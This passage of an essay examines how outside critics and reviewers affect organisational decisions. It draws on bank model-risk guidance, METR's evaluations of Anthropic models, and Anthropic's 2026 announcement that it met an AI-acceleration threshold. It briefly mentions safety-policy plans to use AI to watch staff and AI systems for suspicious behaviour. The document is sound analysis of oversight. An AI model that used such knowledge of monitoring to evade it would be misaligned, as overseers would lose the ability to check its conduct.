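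The new guidance keeps competence and influence under slightly different names and replaces incentives with independence. The regulators have relaxed most of the supporting provisions, so the standard is less strict than it may look. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the old guidance dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, reviewers' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. The regulators now write that the quality of a review depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". They mention incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest that banks should manage.

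The new approach has some merit. A small bank can waste a lot of money on a separate department that does only perfunctory reviews, and a rigorous review by a colleague is better than a sloppy one by a stranger. But rigour is hard to judge from outside, whereas anyone can check whom a reviewer reports to and who sets her pay. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also suggests that the definition should address incentives separately.

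The regulators have also made the guidance explicitly voluntary. Davis Polk, another law firm, writes that bank examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law. Under the new guidance, regulators will not criticize a bank just for failing to comply, but they can still act if poor management of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing.

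An AI company could still adopt the bankers' standard of effective challenge. METR clearly has the expertise to review a risk report, though people disagree about its independence. It has almost no standing to effect a change, since it can publish a criticism but cannot delay a release. To meet the standard, a company would have to give someone that standing, perhaps by requiring an internal team that does not report to the head of product to sign off on a launch.

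The bankers' rule on timing may be even more useful. Banks generally have a model reviewed before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs to use the model sooner, it should tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company that insists on releasing next month could do the same by limiting the number of customers, barring connections to other software, and stating publicly that the review is unfinished.

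### Reviews that arrive after the release

On 8 May, three months after Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its review of the company's case on automated research. The review came too late to affect the decision to release the model, but Anthropic could still use it to correct the risk report, write a better survey and gather evidence that would give earlier notice of a speed-up, all of which METR recommended.

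Reviewers can work faster if they accept less evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR called its assessment preliminary, which seems right for ten days, but Anthropic received the assessment while it could still delay the launch.

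The choice between a quick review and a thorough one depends on when the harm would occur. Suppose a quick review before release finds 30% of serious faults, and a slow review finds 70% but finishes three months after release. The model stays on sale for six months, any harm would be spread evenly over that time, and the company fixes whatever the reviewers find. The quick review prevents 30% of the harm. The slow review prevents 70% of the harm in the second three months, or 35% of the total, so the two are almost equally effective.

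Doing both would prevent about 54%, assuming the slow review is as likely to find faults the quick one missed as any others. The quick review is much better if the worst harm comes early or is irreversible. For example, if somebody has already copied down a model's instructions for a weapon, the company can't undo that by withdrawing the model. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't stop people from using the model either, so a review that arrives three months later can prevent almost nothing.

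Some of the review can also start before there is a model to review. Before recruiting anyone for the novice trial, the AI company could have shown reviewers the trial's design and the assumptions it would use to decide about the release based on the result. Reviewers would have needed only a few days to ask why the trial included no practised users. The later review could then have focused on the trial's findings.

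### Five days in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Someone who knew only about these two statements would naturally assume that METR had changed Anthropic's mind.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares and explains the policy behind them. Anthropic meets the threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if it observes or expects a year of progress equal to two years at the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that AI doing research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling progress just by hiring more people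 would not count.

Anthropic had been moving towards its announcement for some time. In August, as SiliconANGLE reported, the company said it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before. The private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, already called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. The main steps that followed were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
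|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessments |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
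| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold |

The entry for 2 November is the strongest evidence against the simple story. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator three days before METR published anything on the subject, and by then the company already thought it might be about to meet the threshold.

The two organisations were also answering different questions. METR was judging the models Anthropic had in July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where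 the company is heading.

Both sides had studied much of the same internal data, so each could have reached its conclusion independently. Anthropic also had a legal reason to speak up, because a company that is selling shares can get into trouble if it leaves out something important to investors. Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the statement whatever METR wrote.

None of this proves that METR had no effect. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, and Anthropic checked the text for confidential information before publication. People at the company could have heard METR's opinion in October and changed their own before the first amendment, which would make the publication date irrelevant. An outsider who has only the dates cannot tell whether METR persuaded Anthropic, only sped up its decision, or made no difference. Finding out would require Anthropic's dated records of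 the decision, including the reasons people gave at the time.

It is also too early to say how much the announcement changed. Anthropic's policy sets out plans for this situation, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. So far it has changed how it describes its position but has not yet made the decisions that are supposed to follow.

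A company that sets a threshold should decide in advance how it will respond when the threshold is met. If an AI company promises to add strict safeguards whenever experienced users get dangerous help in a test, a reviewer who demonstrates such help does not have to argue for the safeguards again. The promise loses most of its value if the company waits until the threshold is met to decide what meeting it means.

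### Signs of a performative review

Outsiders can rarely observe directly whether a review could have changed the decision, because an unchanged plan may simply have been a good plan. They have to rely on signs that the review was performative, and the cases suggest four:

- No decision is still open when the findings arrive.
- Nobody has to reply to the findings.
- Nobody keeps a record of what changed.
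- The plan's author chose the critic.

| Case | Decision still open? | Duty to reply? | Record of changes? | Who chose the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2013 | Yes | No | None public | The command |
| Israel's devil's advocate office, 2023 | Yes | None known | None public | Military intelligence |
| Team B, 1976 | Yes | Partly, since the analysts had to debate the outsiders | Yes, both assessments are now public | People who thought the official estimate too mild |
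| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Yes | Officials listed 22 lessons | Yes | The government tested itself |
| METR's review of May 2026 | Not the release of Opus 4.6 | None known, though Anthropic answered | Yes, METR published two versions | Anthropic |

Criticism will almost certainly change nothing if no decision is still open. But it is easy to wrongly assume that none is, since a review that is too late for one decision may be in time for another, as METR's was. Even when a decision is open, criticism is far from guaranteed to change it. The plans for Syria and the defences around Gaza were both open to change the whole time critics were warning about them.

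The lack of a duty to reply fits the Central Command case best, where nothing else clearly stood between the red team and the commander. It explains less about Israel, where the colonel did reply to the analyst but gave a reason that was wrong. A duty to reply makes criticism harder to overlook but does not improve anyone's judgement. Managers can also satisfy it with a form letter, so an outsider should check whether the reply mentions the specific assumption the critic attacked.

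A missing record is a weaker sign, especially where secrecy is normal. Israel's commanders may have kept careful notes that the public will not see for decades. A good record also doesn't prove that anyone acted. The one officials kept for Cygnus shows that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. But a record lets a journalist or a parliamentary committee count how many criticisms an organisation acted on, rather than argue about whether it took them seriously.

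The choice of critic is the least reliable of the four. Anthropic chose METR and got a review that called its evidence inadequate. The government's analysts did not choose Team B, whose backers picked people for the conclusions they already held. A better test would be whether whoever chose the critic could predict the answer. A company that hires a consultant known for approving everything fails that test, and so did the people who assembled Team B, even though they wanted the panel to disagree with the agencies.

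Team B shows no strong sign of being performative, yet if it affected the estimate of Soviet weapons at all, it made the estimate worse. An outsider can use the signs to judge whether a critic had a chance to change the decision, but needs to look at the evidence to judge whether the critic was right.

These cases are also a badly biased sample. Suppose organisations receive 1,000 serious challenges to their plans, of which 100 are right, and they act on half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. In 50 cases they ignore a critic who was right, and a disaster and an inquiry follow. In another 50 they listen to a critic who was right, and no disaster occurs. They also reject 450 mistaken criticisms, which everyone forgets, and act on 450 others, which costs some money and causes some delay. A reader who knows only about the disasters will think that critics are always right and always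 ignored, although in this example they were right one time in ten and organisations listened half the time.

Team B escaped this filter because its mistakes became part of a long political argument and the documents eventually became public. To learn how often criticism improves a decision, a researcher would have to start from the challenges instead of the disasters. Banks may be the best place to look, because they have reviewed their models under some version of "effective challenge" since 2011 and regulators encourage them to document recommendations, responses and exceptions. If a few large banks opened their files, a researcher could draw 200 challenges at random, see what the model's owners did about each, and compare the model's later predictions with what happened.
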